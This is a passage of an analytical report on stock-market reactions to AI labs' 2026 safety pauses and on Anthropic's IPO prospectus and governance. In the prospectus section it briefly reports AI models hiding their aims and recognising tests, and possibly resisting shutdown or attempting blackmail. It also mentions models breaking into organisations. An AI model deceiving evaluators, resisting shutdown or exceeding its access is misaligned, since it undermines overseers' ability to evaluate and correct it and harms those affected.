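| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses again | Most work with its best models and tools | On 28 September, the S&P 500 fell 0.8% and Nvidia rose | US bond yields at their highest since 2007, Nvidia share buyback |
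| 28 September | Press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | The same moves on 28 September | The same news |

Nvidia's 4.6% fall over a week in August was quite ordinary for the stock and needs no special explanation. *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* (2026), a page of price statistics, puts the stock's volatility over the previous year at 36.66%, which is about 2.3% a day, or roughly 5% over five trading days.

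Microsoft's share price wouldn't have revealed much about OpenAI's pauses either. Microsoft owned roughly 27% of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring. If OpenAI was worth $1,250bn and a pause cut that by 5%, Microsoft would have lost about $17bn. That is about 0.6% of Microsoft's market value in November 2023, and its shares often move more than that in a day for no obvious reason.

### Restraint by one company, by all, or after an accident

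The reason a company pauses affects which share prices should move. If one lab pauses by choice while the others carry on, it may lose customers to them, so its value should fall and theirs should rise. Chipmakers' share prices should barely change, because the rivals will buy chips to serve the extra customers.

If every lab slows down together, no lab loses customers to a competitor. Chipmakers lose sales, but the companies that buy chips might gain because they can spend less. Businesses that feared competition from better AI models get more time before they face it.

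When an accident forces a delay, the company's value falls mainly because investors have learned that its product is dangerous or its controls are poor. The pause itself may limit the damage. Rivals could gain customers, or their value could fall too if investors expect new regulation of the whole industry.

| | The company that pauses | Its rivals | Chipmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company pauses by choice | Falls if customers leave | Rise | Little change |
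| All companies slow down | Could rise or fall | Could rise or fall | Fall |
| An accident forces a delay | Falls, mainly because of the accident | Could rise or fall | Little change, unless others slow down too |

OpenAI's two training pauses followed accidents. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to voluntary restraint, because it acted on a test result before releasing the model, though it was already under heavy pressure over the earlier incidents. Meta's delay was also one company's decision.

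In his essay, Amodei called on all AI companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to have outside evaluators confirm that they had. "Pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress," he wrote, according to International Business Times' *Global Tech Stocks Tumble as AI Leaders' Slowdown Warnings Spook Investors*. Anthropic committed to giving the evaluators the same access as its employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company gave up any revenue by making this safety commitment.

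### Monday 14 September

Amodei published the essay on a Saturday. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, quickly agreed with him. Altman's interview with Fortune about OpenAI's listing came out the same day as the essay. Investors in most markets could not react until Monday 14 September.

The S&P 500 fell only 0.48%, but shares in companies that supply AI hardware fell much more. The main index of chip stocks lost 5.9%, reducing its gain for the year to 57%, according to The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026). Micron fell more than 5%, and Broadcom and AMD more than 4% each. In South Korea, falling shares in the memory chip makers Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix pulled the main index down 3.3%.

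Nvidia fell 3.4%. Google Finance (2026) gives its β, or sensitivity to the market, as 2.22. With α set at zero, its abnormal return was:

−3.4% − (2.22 × −0.48%) = −2.3%

The move equals about one standard deviation of Nvidia's daily returns. If those returns follow a normal distribution, the stock does at least this badly on about one day in six. This frequency slightly understates how unusual the move was, because the volatility figure includes Nvidia's reactions to the whole market. Even so, Nvidia's price alone can't show that investors reacted to the essay.

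Nvidia's abnormal return depends on the benchmark, as in the earlier example of a shock to the whole AI sector. Nvidia is a large part of the S&P 500, so its fall helped pull the index down. If the index would have been flat without the AI news, Nvidia's abnormal return was the full −3.4%. Compared with other chipmakers, it was +2.5%.

The next table applies the same method to other shares and indexes. The adjusted figures assume a β of 1, except for Nvidia's. SoftBank's figure uses Japan's Nikkei index, which fell 0.8%. The moves for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are from late that morning, so they can't be compared with the market's closing level.

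| | Move | When | After allowing for the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | −10.7% | Tokyo close | −9.9% |
| Chip stocks | −5.9% | Close | −5.4% |
| Nvidia | −3.4% | Close | −2.3% |
| SpaceX, owner of Musk's AI business | −2% | Close | −1.5% |
| Communication services | +2.8% | Close | +3.3% |
| Software stocks | +3.3% | Close | +3.8% |
| Amazon | −1.6% | Late morning | |
| Meta | +1.4% | Late morning | |
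| Microsoft | +1.6% | Late morning | |
| Alphabet | Almost +2% | Late morning | |

Meta had been down more than 1.4% earlier that morning, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that the communication services sector closed higher. Meta and Alphabet make up much of that sector's value, so its gain suggests that at least one of them closed much higher.

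#### Oil and interest rates

Investors had other bad news that Monday. Brent crude neared $110 a barrel after an attack closed an important Saudi pipeline. The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5% for the first time since 2023, and traders saw about a 90% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates two days later. RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026) attributes most of the day's movement in the main US indexes to oil. Primack (2026), in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar*, thought it was hard to separate the effect of the AI news from that of oil and interest rates.

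That is a good reason to ignore the fall in the S&P 500, but it doesn't explain why chip and software stocks moved so far apart. Software stocks also tend to suffer when interest rates rise, yet they rallied. The ten-year yield ended the day slightly lower, at 4.961%, so rising yields are a poor explanation for a 5.9% fall in chip stocks between Friday's close and Monday's. The AI news very probably caused much of that fall.

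Autodesk, which makes design software, gained 7.8%. Software's gains may partly have been a rebound. These companies had lost value earlier because investors feared that AI would undercut them, according to AP's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*. But the gains came on the day that AI leaders called for slower progress, which was probably more than coincidence.

#### Why the biggest spenders gained

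The pattern fits a slowdown by all companies much better than a slowdown by one. If investors had expected only Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down, they would have had little reason to sell chipmakers' shares, because other customers would have kept buying chips.

*Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports how Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, explained the gains at Microsoft and Alphabet. Luria said that if AI keeps improving fast, these companies will keep building data centres to meet demand. If progress slows, they can stop building and earn money from the ones they have, so revenue could keep rising while spending falls. He compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which sharply increased its cash flow.

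Dan Ives, another technology analyst, thought instead that Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. He also noted that China wasn't slowing down. One Chinese lab, Z.AI, had raised another $5bn that weekend. Ives treated the slowdown as limited to two companies, which can explain why Meta's shares rose but not why chip stocks fell.

Losses could also spread beyond chip suppliers. Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at the online bank Swissquote, asked who would pay for the new infrastructure if the race slowed, since the leases, debts and power contracts would remain. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone had agreed to $517bn of computing commitments in the 11 months to August. That was about eight times its annual revenue run rate of $65bn. A lab with such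 contracts may not save money by training less.

Diversified investors lost relatively little that day. An index fund lost about half a percent, partly because of oil, while SoftBank's shareholders lost more than 10%. More stocks in the S&P 500 rose than fell, and gains in software and communication services offset part of the losses in chips. This supports the earlier argument that investors who own the whole market should find it easier to accept a slowdown by every lab than a pause by one.

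#### How seriously investors took it

Share prices reflect both how likely investors think an event is and how much they expect it to cost, so the small fall in the index doesn't show that they expected a slowdown to cost them little. The same fall could reflect concern about a severe but unlikely slowdown or a milder, more probable one. If investors expected a slowdown to cut chipmakers' value by 40%, an abnormal return of −5.4% would mean that they now saw it as about 13 or 14 percentage points more likely than before. If they expected a cut of only 20%, it would mean an increase of 27 points.

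Investors had reasons to doubt that a slowdown would happen. Luria called a slowdown all-or-nothing and noted that the labs had not announced a halt to training. "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down," he told Roytburg. President Trump had dismissed the warnings over the weekend, which made a government-imposed slowdown less likely. Some of the alarm also predated 14 September, because an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned a few days earlier with a warning that AI could kill everyone. The market moves that day may therefore leave out part of the reaction to the warnings. They also reflect the response to a proposal, since no lab had yet slowed down.

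#### Why SoftBank fell most

SoftBank's fall was too large to be normal daily noise, but nobody can separate its two causes, because Altman endorsed a slowdown and postponed the listing on the same day. AP notes that waiting until 2027 would delay a large amount of cash for SoftBank and other early investors. Microsoft, which also owned a big stake in OpenAI, was up that morning. It depends much less on selling that stake, and it would save money if it could build fewer data centres.

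Altman gave safety as his reason, saying that this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". He may have given up little by waiting. Hindustan Times, which describes the remark as a dig at Anthropic, reports that OpenAI had already indicated that it probably wouldn't be ready to list before 2027. If investors knew this, they had less reason to react to the postponement, and more of SoftBank's fall must come from the call for a slowdown. If they had still hoped for a listing in 2026, the fall is better evidence of their need for cash than of their view of safety.

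### The weeks that followed

Investors' alarm faded quickly. On Monday 21 September, AMD's shares rose 10%, Intel's rose 12%, and the Nasdaq closed at a record high, according to reporter.gr's *Οι Magnificent Seven επιστρέφουν δυναμικά, με ράλι της Meta*. AMD's shares had fallen more than 4% a week earlier.

Meta's shares rose 11% that day, their biggest daily gain in over a year, adding $192bn to the company's value. Its new Muse assistant, which is free but has paid plans for heavy users, had reached the top of Apple's App Store. Investors were rewarding a popular product that might give Meta income besides advertising. The gain isn't evidence that they liked the earlier delay, which may not have affected Muse.

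Meta's gain still gives a sense of what a short delay can cost. Suppose Meta could have had the same success a month earlier, and that its investors want a return of 10% a year. Waiting a month for $192bn of value would then cost them about $1.6bn, and far more if a competitor had used that month to win the same customers.

News of OpenAI's second pause spread over the weekend of 26 and 27 September, and a report that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra followed on Monday. The S&P 500 fell 0.8% that day and the Nasdaq 0.9%. La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 9/28/2026* (2026) attributes the losses to bond yields, which reached their highest level since 2007. Nvidia rose after announcing a large share buyback.

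If investors had expected OpenAI's pause to spread across the industry, Nvidia's shares should have struggled to rise, even with a buyback. The price is consistent with a pause by one company, whose rivals would go on buying chips, but equally consistent with investors ignoring the pause. The Nasdaq closed that day about 1.9% above its level on the Friday before Amodei's essay, despite two further setbacks at OpenAI.

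Ordinary financial worries caused a larger fall in October, when the Nasdaq lost 4.5% in one week, compared with 0.6% on 14 September. Asianet Newsable's *Nasdaq 100 Sees Best Day In Nearly A Month* links the October fall to doubts about whether AI revenue could keep up with spending, and to signs of financial distress at CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power. Some traders were dissatisfied with Anthropic's growth, even though its quarterly sales had risen from $11.6bn to $16.8bn.

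### The argument over a discount

Investors also disagreed publicly about how the warnings should affect the price of an AI lab. Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist, noted that companies must disclose known business risks before they go public. He said investors would demand a substantial discount if the safety claims were true, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital had co-led Anthropic's latest private round, was less concerned. "Anthropic will IPO. The market knows how to price risk," he wrote. Gerstner had also invested in OpenAI, so he stood to gain if other investors agreed with him.

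The two positions are compatible, because pricing a risk normally means paying less for the company, but they differ on how much less. Shareholders can't lose more than they paid, so a 10% chance of an accident that destroys the company should lower its price by about 10%. At the $2,000bn valuation then under discussion for Anthropic, that would be $200bn.

A smaller accident justifies a much smaller discount. Amodei warned that agents might soon be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If Anthropic faced a 5% chance of having to pay $300bn for such an event, the expected cost would be $15bn, or less than 1% of its value. Human extinction wouldn't justify a discount relative to other shares, because it would wipe out every portfolio. Palihapitiya's discount therefore depends on a fairly high chance of an accident, or a government response, that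 ruins the lab but leaves the rest of the economy intact.

This would be a discount for danger rather than restraint. The danger lowers a lab's value whether or not the lab pauses, and restraint could recover some of the loss. If a pause cut the chance of ruin from 10% to 5%, it would add $100bn to a lab worth $2,000bn, before counting any lost business. Amodei's essay contained both a warning and a proposal for restraint, so a fall in price after it could mean that investors believed the warning, disliked the proposal, or both.

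John Coffee, a securities law expert at Columbia Law School, told Hindustan Times that SEC-approved disclosures of the danger would limit Anthropic's liability for securities fraud if disaster struck. They would not protect it from lawsuits over harm caused by its products. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, has warned of the "mother of all product-liability lawsuits".

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said on 15 September that slower releases of advanced models wouldn't hurt OpenAI's business or revenue growth, because the intelligence already available was "massive". Primack also thought the labs had an enormous amount of untapped revenue in existing models. Hindustan Times argued that current models were more than good enough for the businesses that provide most of Anthropic's income, and that a slowdown could even help the company if the makers of cheaper open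 models had to slow down too.

OpenAI's third-quarter results fit Friar's claim. Revenue rose by about 50% from the previous quarter to $10bn, although the company paused training twice in that period, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. But the results are weak evidence for the claim, because a training pause affects the products a company can sell months later, and GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't due until the fourth quarter. Friar also had a reason to reassure investors, since OpenAI was trying to raise money from them.

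Hornstein, however, reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the labs' promises had worried some startups that use their models. A startup often designs its product around the abilities it expects the next model to have, so a delay may matter more to it than to a bank that uses AI to summarise documents. If such customers moved to a lab that had not paused, Friar's argument would fail for a pause by one lab but could still hold for a slowdown by all of them.

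### What OpenAI's new investors paid

OpenAI's autumn funding round provided the only direct valuation of a lab that had repeatedly paused. Talks had begun by mid-September and lasted until November.

| Date in 2026 | Valuation | Money |
|---|---|---|
| March | $852bn | $122bn raised |
| Mid-September | At least $1,200bn | In talks |
| Late September | $1,400bn | At least $30bn sought |
| 6 November | $1,250bn | About $11bn received |
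| 12 November | $1,250bn | $15bn raised |

OpenAI closed part of the round at a valuation 47% above March's but 11% below its target. By 6 November investors including Coatue and T. Rowe Price had sent the first $11bn, and the total could still reach $20bn, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*.

Investors would still pay far more for OpenAI than in March, even after an accident, two training pauses and a shelved model. That doesn't show they approved of the restraint, because OpenAI's quarterly revenue grew by about half in the third quarter alone, which is enough to account for the higher valuation.

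The $150bn shortfall is more likely to have come from something that affected both OpenAI and Anthropic than from a restraint discount specific to OpenAI. Reports of the $1,400bn target appeared on 29 September, the day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI and its bankers evidently thought they could get that price despite the pauses. They lowered it later, during a slump in AI shares. Buyers of Anthropic's shares were also cutting their estimates of its value, from $1,500bn to between $1,200bn and $1,300bn, although Anthropic had not shelved a model or postponed its listing.

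The cost of data centres was one such cause, and politics was another. On 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections, shares in companies that build and equip data centres suffered what AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) called a wipeout. Investors feared that the election results would lead to new obstacles to construction. In September, Hindustan Times had warned that the safety panic could feed public anger about jobs and electricity prices until politicians froze data centre building or temporarily halted AI development. If safety warnings did add to that anger, they lowered the value of AI companies by making compulsory restraint more likely. It's very hard to say how much they contributed, because voters were already complaining about electricity bills and jobs.

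## Anthropic's stock market listing, October to December 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, a week after OpenAI's $15bn funding round. Members of the public could now buy shares in a company whose chief executive had called for slower AI development two months earlier, and investors who disliked that idea could sell theirs.

A company that sells shares to the public must give buyers a prospectus, which describes its business, finances and risks. A draft of Anthropic's reached investors and reporters in September, and the company published the full version on 26 October. About 80 of the draft's 261 pages covered risks and 48 covered the business, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. In the prospectus for SpaceX, which listed in June, about 38 of 277 pages covered risks.

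### What the prospectus told buyers about safety

Anthropic told buyers that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people misused it, turned it into a weapon or gave it a high degree of autonomy, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Nolan notes that Anthropic acknowledged this concern within its own organisation. Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%.

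The more specific warnings are probably more useful to an investor, because they concern Anthropic's ability to keep its safety commitments. Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. A model that misbehaved in this work could introduce faults into later models. Anthropic also said that its models had become better at hiding their aims, and that its ability to measure their safety "may decline as a result". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that models could "resist shutdown" or try blackmail, and that new models might arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate them properly.

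A promise to hold back an unsafe model depends on tests that can identify one. In the draft, Anthropic called models' awareness of being tested a "significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety. So even an investor who fully trusted the founders could not be sure that the company would hold back an unsafe model.

Anthropic also described its safety positions as a business risk. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's fear of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". According to Constantin, the company's listed risks included investigations, selective enforcement of rules, unfavourable treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that could affect its employees.

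Government agencies provide less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. At the company's third-quarter revenue pace, losing all of that business would cost it under $700m a year. But officials can do far more damage by other means. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled them for every customer to be sure of complying. The department later lifted the restrictions. Investors can't easily tell how much of this trouble Anthropic would have avoided if its leaders had spoken out less.

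Anthropic also warned buyers that it might put its mission ahead of their returns. It said its structure might lead it to make decisions that could hurt its finances, even in the long run, and reduce the value of its shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose.

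Anthropic balanced this by claiming that safety helps the business, listing among its main advantages a culture in which "frontier AI capability and safety are mutually reinforcing". This could well be true for customers such as banks, which want a model that reliably follows instructions. But a product earns nothing while it is delayed, so the claim is little guide to what would happen when safety required a delay.

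Anthropic also gave no figure for its safety spending in the draft, though it called the work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear. In September it had disclosed that safety work used roughly 6% of its research computing power in a sample week in July. An investor could treat that as a rough minimum, since it leaves out the cost of any product delays.

Readers disagreed about how alarming the document was. Nolan thought it contained perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company about to list. Mowshowitz, a blogger who read the full filing closely, thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, and had tried to sound as much like a normal company as it could. Both descriptions are fair, because the warnings are extreme compared with those of other companies but mild compared with what Amodei says in public.

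### How a warning limits liability

Companies have a strong legal reason to disclose risks before they list, and Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that they commonly disclose a wide range of them.

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors who bought shares in an offering can sue the company if its filing misstated an important fact or left one out. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. They can generally claim the difference between what they paid, up to the offering price, and what the shares are now worth.

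Suppose Anthropic had sold its shares at $83 without mentioning that its models might act against instructions, and a model had then caused a disaster and the shares had fallen to $50. Buyers could claim $33 a share, or about $32bn if they still held all 980 million shares sold in the offering. Someone who had paid $111.50 on the first morning could also claim only $33 a share. Anthropic would owe less if it proved that something else had caused part of the fall. If it had clearly described the danger beforehand, the buyers would have a much weaker case.

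In 1995, Congress gave listed companies extra protection for their forecasts, but the protection doesn't cover forecasts made in initial public offerings. A company selling shares to the public for the first time therefore has even more reason to be thorough.

A risk warning gives a company less legal protection if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue a suit against Alphabet on roughly these grounds, alleging that it had left its risk warnings unchanged after discovering a privacy flaw in its social network, Google+. By the time Anthropic published its prospectus, its models had broken into three organisations, so a purely hypothetical warning about misbehaving models would have been risky. The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomous AI could do.

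The law professor John Coffee pointed out in September that disclosure doesn't protect a company from lawsuits by people its products harm. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups, not shareholders, is already suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. Anthropic's risk warnings might even help the groups' case by showing that the company knew of the dangers.

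The prospectus is weak evidence of Anthropic's intentions, because a company that never meant to delay a product would have almost the same legal reason to warn that it might. The warning still slightly reduces the legal risk of holding back a model, because shareholders who lose money as a result will find it hard to argue that they weren't warned.

### Who controls Anthropic after the listing

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust could choose most of Anthropic's directors before the listing, and they kept that power. The founders gained control of most other shareholder votes through a new company, Founder LLC. The table, based mainly on NDTV Profit's account, shows the five classes of shares.

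| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and many earlier shareholders | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the total |
| F | Founder LLC, which belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, but generally has no other vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only |
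| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires one |

Classes E, F and T carry no claim on profits. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each continuing founder gets one vote on how to use the single Class F share. While all seven founders remain, four of them can therefore outvote all public shareholders on any question put to a general vote, even though the seven together own only about 10% of the company.

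Issuing new shares can't dilute the founders' votes, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Their special share lasts until about three years after fewer than three of them remain at Anthropic. The board will then split into three groups serving three-year terms, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains. Public shareholders will have more influence by then, but only about a third of the directors will come up for election each year.

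The trustees can't dismiss Amodei directly. A company's board normally chooses its chief executive, so they would have to appoint directors willing to dismiss him. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 but had to reinstate him within five days, so the trustees would need support from employees as well as a majority on the board. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks well suited to governing a company but not to AI safety.

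The Trust's power over the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from some normal requirements. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the board's nominations and governance committee. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House.

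It's unclear what would happen if the trustees decided the founders had lost their devotion to safety. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, a critical Los Angeles Times column, calls this one of the murkier aspects of the arrangement. The founders and employees acting together can overrule the Trust, and the listing made thousands of current and former employees into millionaires. Many can now see every day how much money a delay for safety might cost them. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which gives them less personal reason to resist a delay, though some may want to protect the value of what they plan to give away.

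### What ordinary shareholders can do

The Los Angeles Times column says shareholders can do "nothing" if Anthropic's managers prove unequal to the task, which is nearly true of voting. Even if every Class A share supported a proposal for stricter testing, or for faster releases, the proposal would get only 49.9% of the vote and fail if the founders voted against it.

The published result of such a vote would also understate outside support by about half. A proposal that won 20% of the total vote would have the support of about 40% of Class A votes (20 ÷ 49.9). After three votes on the same subject, Anthropic could keep the proposal off the ballot unless it had won 25% of the total, or about half of all Class A votes. Actual outside support would be slightly higher than these Class A figures because the founders also hold Class A shares.

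Because of the holding periods in Rule 14a-8, people who bought in the offering can't file a proposal for a shareholder vote before November 2027, and the SEC may have abolished the rule by then.

Investors who want quicker releases from Anthropic face the same obstacles as those who want slower ones, even if they buy a large stake. They can't replace the board, and the company's structure makes a hostile takeover very difficult.

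Delaware lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue its directors for failing to balance profit, the interests of people the company affects and its public purpose. They need to hold 2% of the shares or $2m worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's first closing price, $2m is about 20,600 shares, which an activist group could afford. A shareholder could sue Anthropic's directors for releasing a model recklessly, or for ignoring shareholders' interests by withholding one. Either case would be hard to win, because directors generally meet this duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and a person of sound judgement could have approved it.

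Founder control can hurt shareholders financially. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18bn to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who tried to raise the subject at its annual meetings. The Straits Times cites this as an example of what can happen when a powerful chief executive ignores investors. The activists might not have prevented the harm even if they had won, but Mark Zuckerberg's votes left them no real chance of winning.

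The argument for founder control at Anthropic is that it lets the founders keep the company cautious even if investors push against it. The same voting power would also protect the founders if they became less cautious. Only the trustees could then stop the founders, and they would have to act through the board.

### Two statements about pacing

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. He also said the company would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

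The prospectus was more guarded. As Mowshowitz interprets it, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, as Amodei had promised in September, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Mowshowitz also says that the company's central plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

The two statements conflict in the cases where waiting would be most damaging, even if Amodei meant only that Anthropic will finish checking each model before releasing it and the prospectus was about slowing AI progress in general. If the checks on one model take an extra six months and a competitor releases something similar in the meantime, Amodei's promise requires Anthropic to wait. But when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February, it argued that pausing alone hands the lead to less careful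 companies, and that argument is a reason not to wait.

The promise also sets no threshold and names nobody outside the company who can decide whether a model has met it. Shareholders would probably struggle to sue over it, since courts often treat broad assurances as too vague to mislead anyone. Investors who wanted to know what Anthropic would do in a difficult case would learn more from its past actions. It held back riskier training for several weeks in the summer and refused the Pentagon's terms. It has not publicly withheld a finished, valuable model for many months while its competitors sold theirs.

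#### Whether Anthropic could afford to wait

Anthropic has signed contracts for computing power worth roughly $500bn to $800bn, depending on how one counts. It can't cancel several of them. Payments to SpaceX alone were due to reach about $3.1bn a month in December. Anthropic would still owe that money during a pause, though it could use most of the chips to run models it had already released.

Anthropic also had $131bn in cash before the listing, according to Mowshowitz. It expected about $79.4bn from the public offering and raised another $26bn in a private placement, for a total of roughly $236bn. That would cover the full payments to SpaceX for more than six years, which supports Amodei's claim that the listing made it easier to resist pressure. Anthropic can no longer justify releasing a model early by saying it would otherwise run out of money, although it might still be able to justify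 it by saying it would fall behind competitors.

### The sale

Anthropic originally hoped for a valuation of about $2,000bn. Buyers' estimates were well below that during October and November, but the price recovered sharply once trading began. The table takes the estimates from The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) and most of the rest from The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The valuations at each share price are fully diluted, meaning they include shares Anthropic has promised to employees. Those for the price range are approximate and are calculated from the number of shares.

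| When | What happened | Share price | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early October | Buyers' highest estimate | | $2,000bn |
| Later in October | Estimates after a briefing on Anthropic's finances | | $1,400bn–1,500bn |
| After 5 November | Estimates after a 6.4% fall in the Nasdaq 100 | | $1,200bn–1,300bn, with some at $1,100bn |
| November | Anthropic's proposed range | $70–78 | $1,260bn–1,400bn |
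| 18 November | Final price | $83 | $1,500bn |
| 19 November | First trade | $111.50 | $2,000bn |
| 19 November | Close | $97.17 | $1,750bn |

Anthropic sold 980 million shares for $81.3bn, the largest offering on record. Investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were available, according to Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook. PitchBook estimated that each share was worth $79, somewhat below the offering price and well below the first day's closing price.

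The 17% gain came on a day when the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq each lost more than 2%, as Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reported. Adding the two figures together would not give a valid abnormal return, because a new stock has no past returns from which to estimate its β. Anthropic and its bankers also chose the $83 offer price, and bankers usually set that price below what they think the market will pay. The rise from $83 to $97.17 gave buyers in the offering a paper profit of about $13.9bn.

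Investors evidently don't need a safety mission to get excited about a very large technology listing. SpaceX's valuation rose about 19% on its first day of trading in June, from $1,770bn to $2,100bn. The company was not known for caution about AI, and it gave its risks less than half as many pages as Anthropic's draft did.

### What the demand can show

Before the listing, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggested that a premium valuation would show that the market prefers safety to speed. But investors could also have bought the shares because they didn't care about the safety commitments or didn't believe them. Or they could have marked the shares down because they disliked the commitments, and the business's rapid growth could have hidden the discount.

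The listing produced no obvious sign of a premium. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8bn equals about $67bn a year, so the offering price valued the company at about 22 times its annualised revenue and the first close at about 26 times. OpenAI's new investors had just valued it at about 25 times the $50bn of annualised revenue that it reported to them. This comparison is as rough as it was for the private rounds, so it doesn't rule out a premium.

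Investors and analysts gave mostly commercial reasons for their interest. Gavin Ezekowitz of BFA Global Investors told Moran that Anthropic would capture a large share of the AI opportunity. Art Hogan of B. Riley Wealth Management hoped the debut would help technology shares recover. Vijay Valecha of Century Financial called the listing a "verdict on the wider AI trade", after worries about valuations, rising costs and Jensen Huang's departure from Nvidia. None of them cited Anthropic's safety commitments as a reason to buy.

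Safety could still earn shareholders a premium indirectly. If companies choose Claude because they trust it, safety work raises revenue, and investors who mention only growth may be paying for safety without knowing it. However, they would be rewarding Anthropic for a dependable product rather than for restraint.

#### The fall from $2,000bn

Buyers cut their estimates of Anthropic's value during October and November, first after learning more about its finances and again after the stock market fell. Its revenue had grown by about 45% between the second and third quarters, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing by the company's own standards. The timing suggests that the cuts were not a discount for danger or restraint, because reporters had described the existential risk warnings in the draft by 28 September, and some buyers still thought Anthropic was worth $2,000bn in early October.

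This makes it unlikely that the warnings in the prospectus caused a large fall in value. It's weaker evidence against an earlier discount, because Anthropic had been talking about catastrophe for years, and investors who worried about its priorities could have lowered their valuations long before they saw the draft.

Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research did connect safety with the share price. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), he said that the immediate question was what "model misbehavior" meant for Anthropic's ability to grow, and that small investors had every reason to question its path. He was concerned that dangerous models could hold back the business. That risk would justify a lower share price, and more restraint might reduce the discount.

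David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. If he is right, buyers were funding faster AI development as well as safety work, so their purchases aren't evidence that they favored either.

#### A discount too small to see

If buyers paid 3% less because they expected Anthropic to hold back a model at some point, the discount came to $45bn at the offering price. Their estimates of the company's value had moved by as much as $900bn between early October and mid-November, so prices were too unstable for anyone to detect a 3% discount.

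PitchBook's estimates show the same problem. In June, before anyone outside Anthropic knew the details of its new share structure, PitchBook (2026) listed founder control and the Trust's status among the unknowns that the prospectus would have to resolve. By November, founder control had been confirmed, and PitchBook's estimate of Anthropic's value had risen from at most $875bn to $1,420bn. The new structure may have reduced that value, but growth more than offset any reduction.

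Indifference and disbelief are even harder to tell apart, because investors would ignore a safety commitment in either case. Investors had good reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitments. It had dropped one pause pledge in February, its prospectus made slower development depend on its rivals' behaviour, and it had agreed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power. They also had reason to take the founders seriously, since Anthropic had risked a large part of its business in the dispute with the Pentagon.

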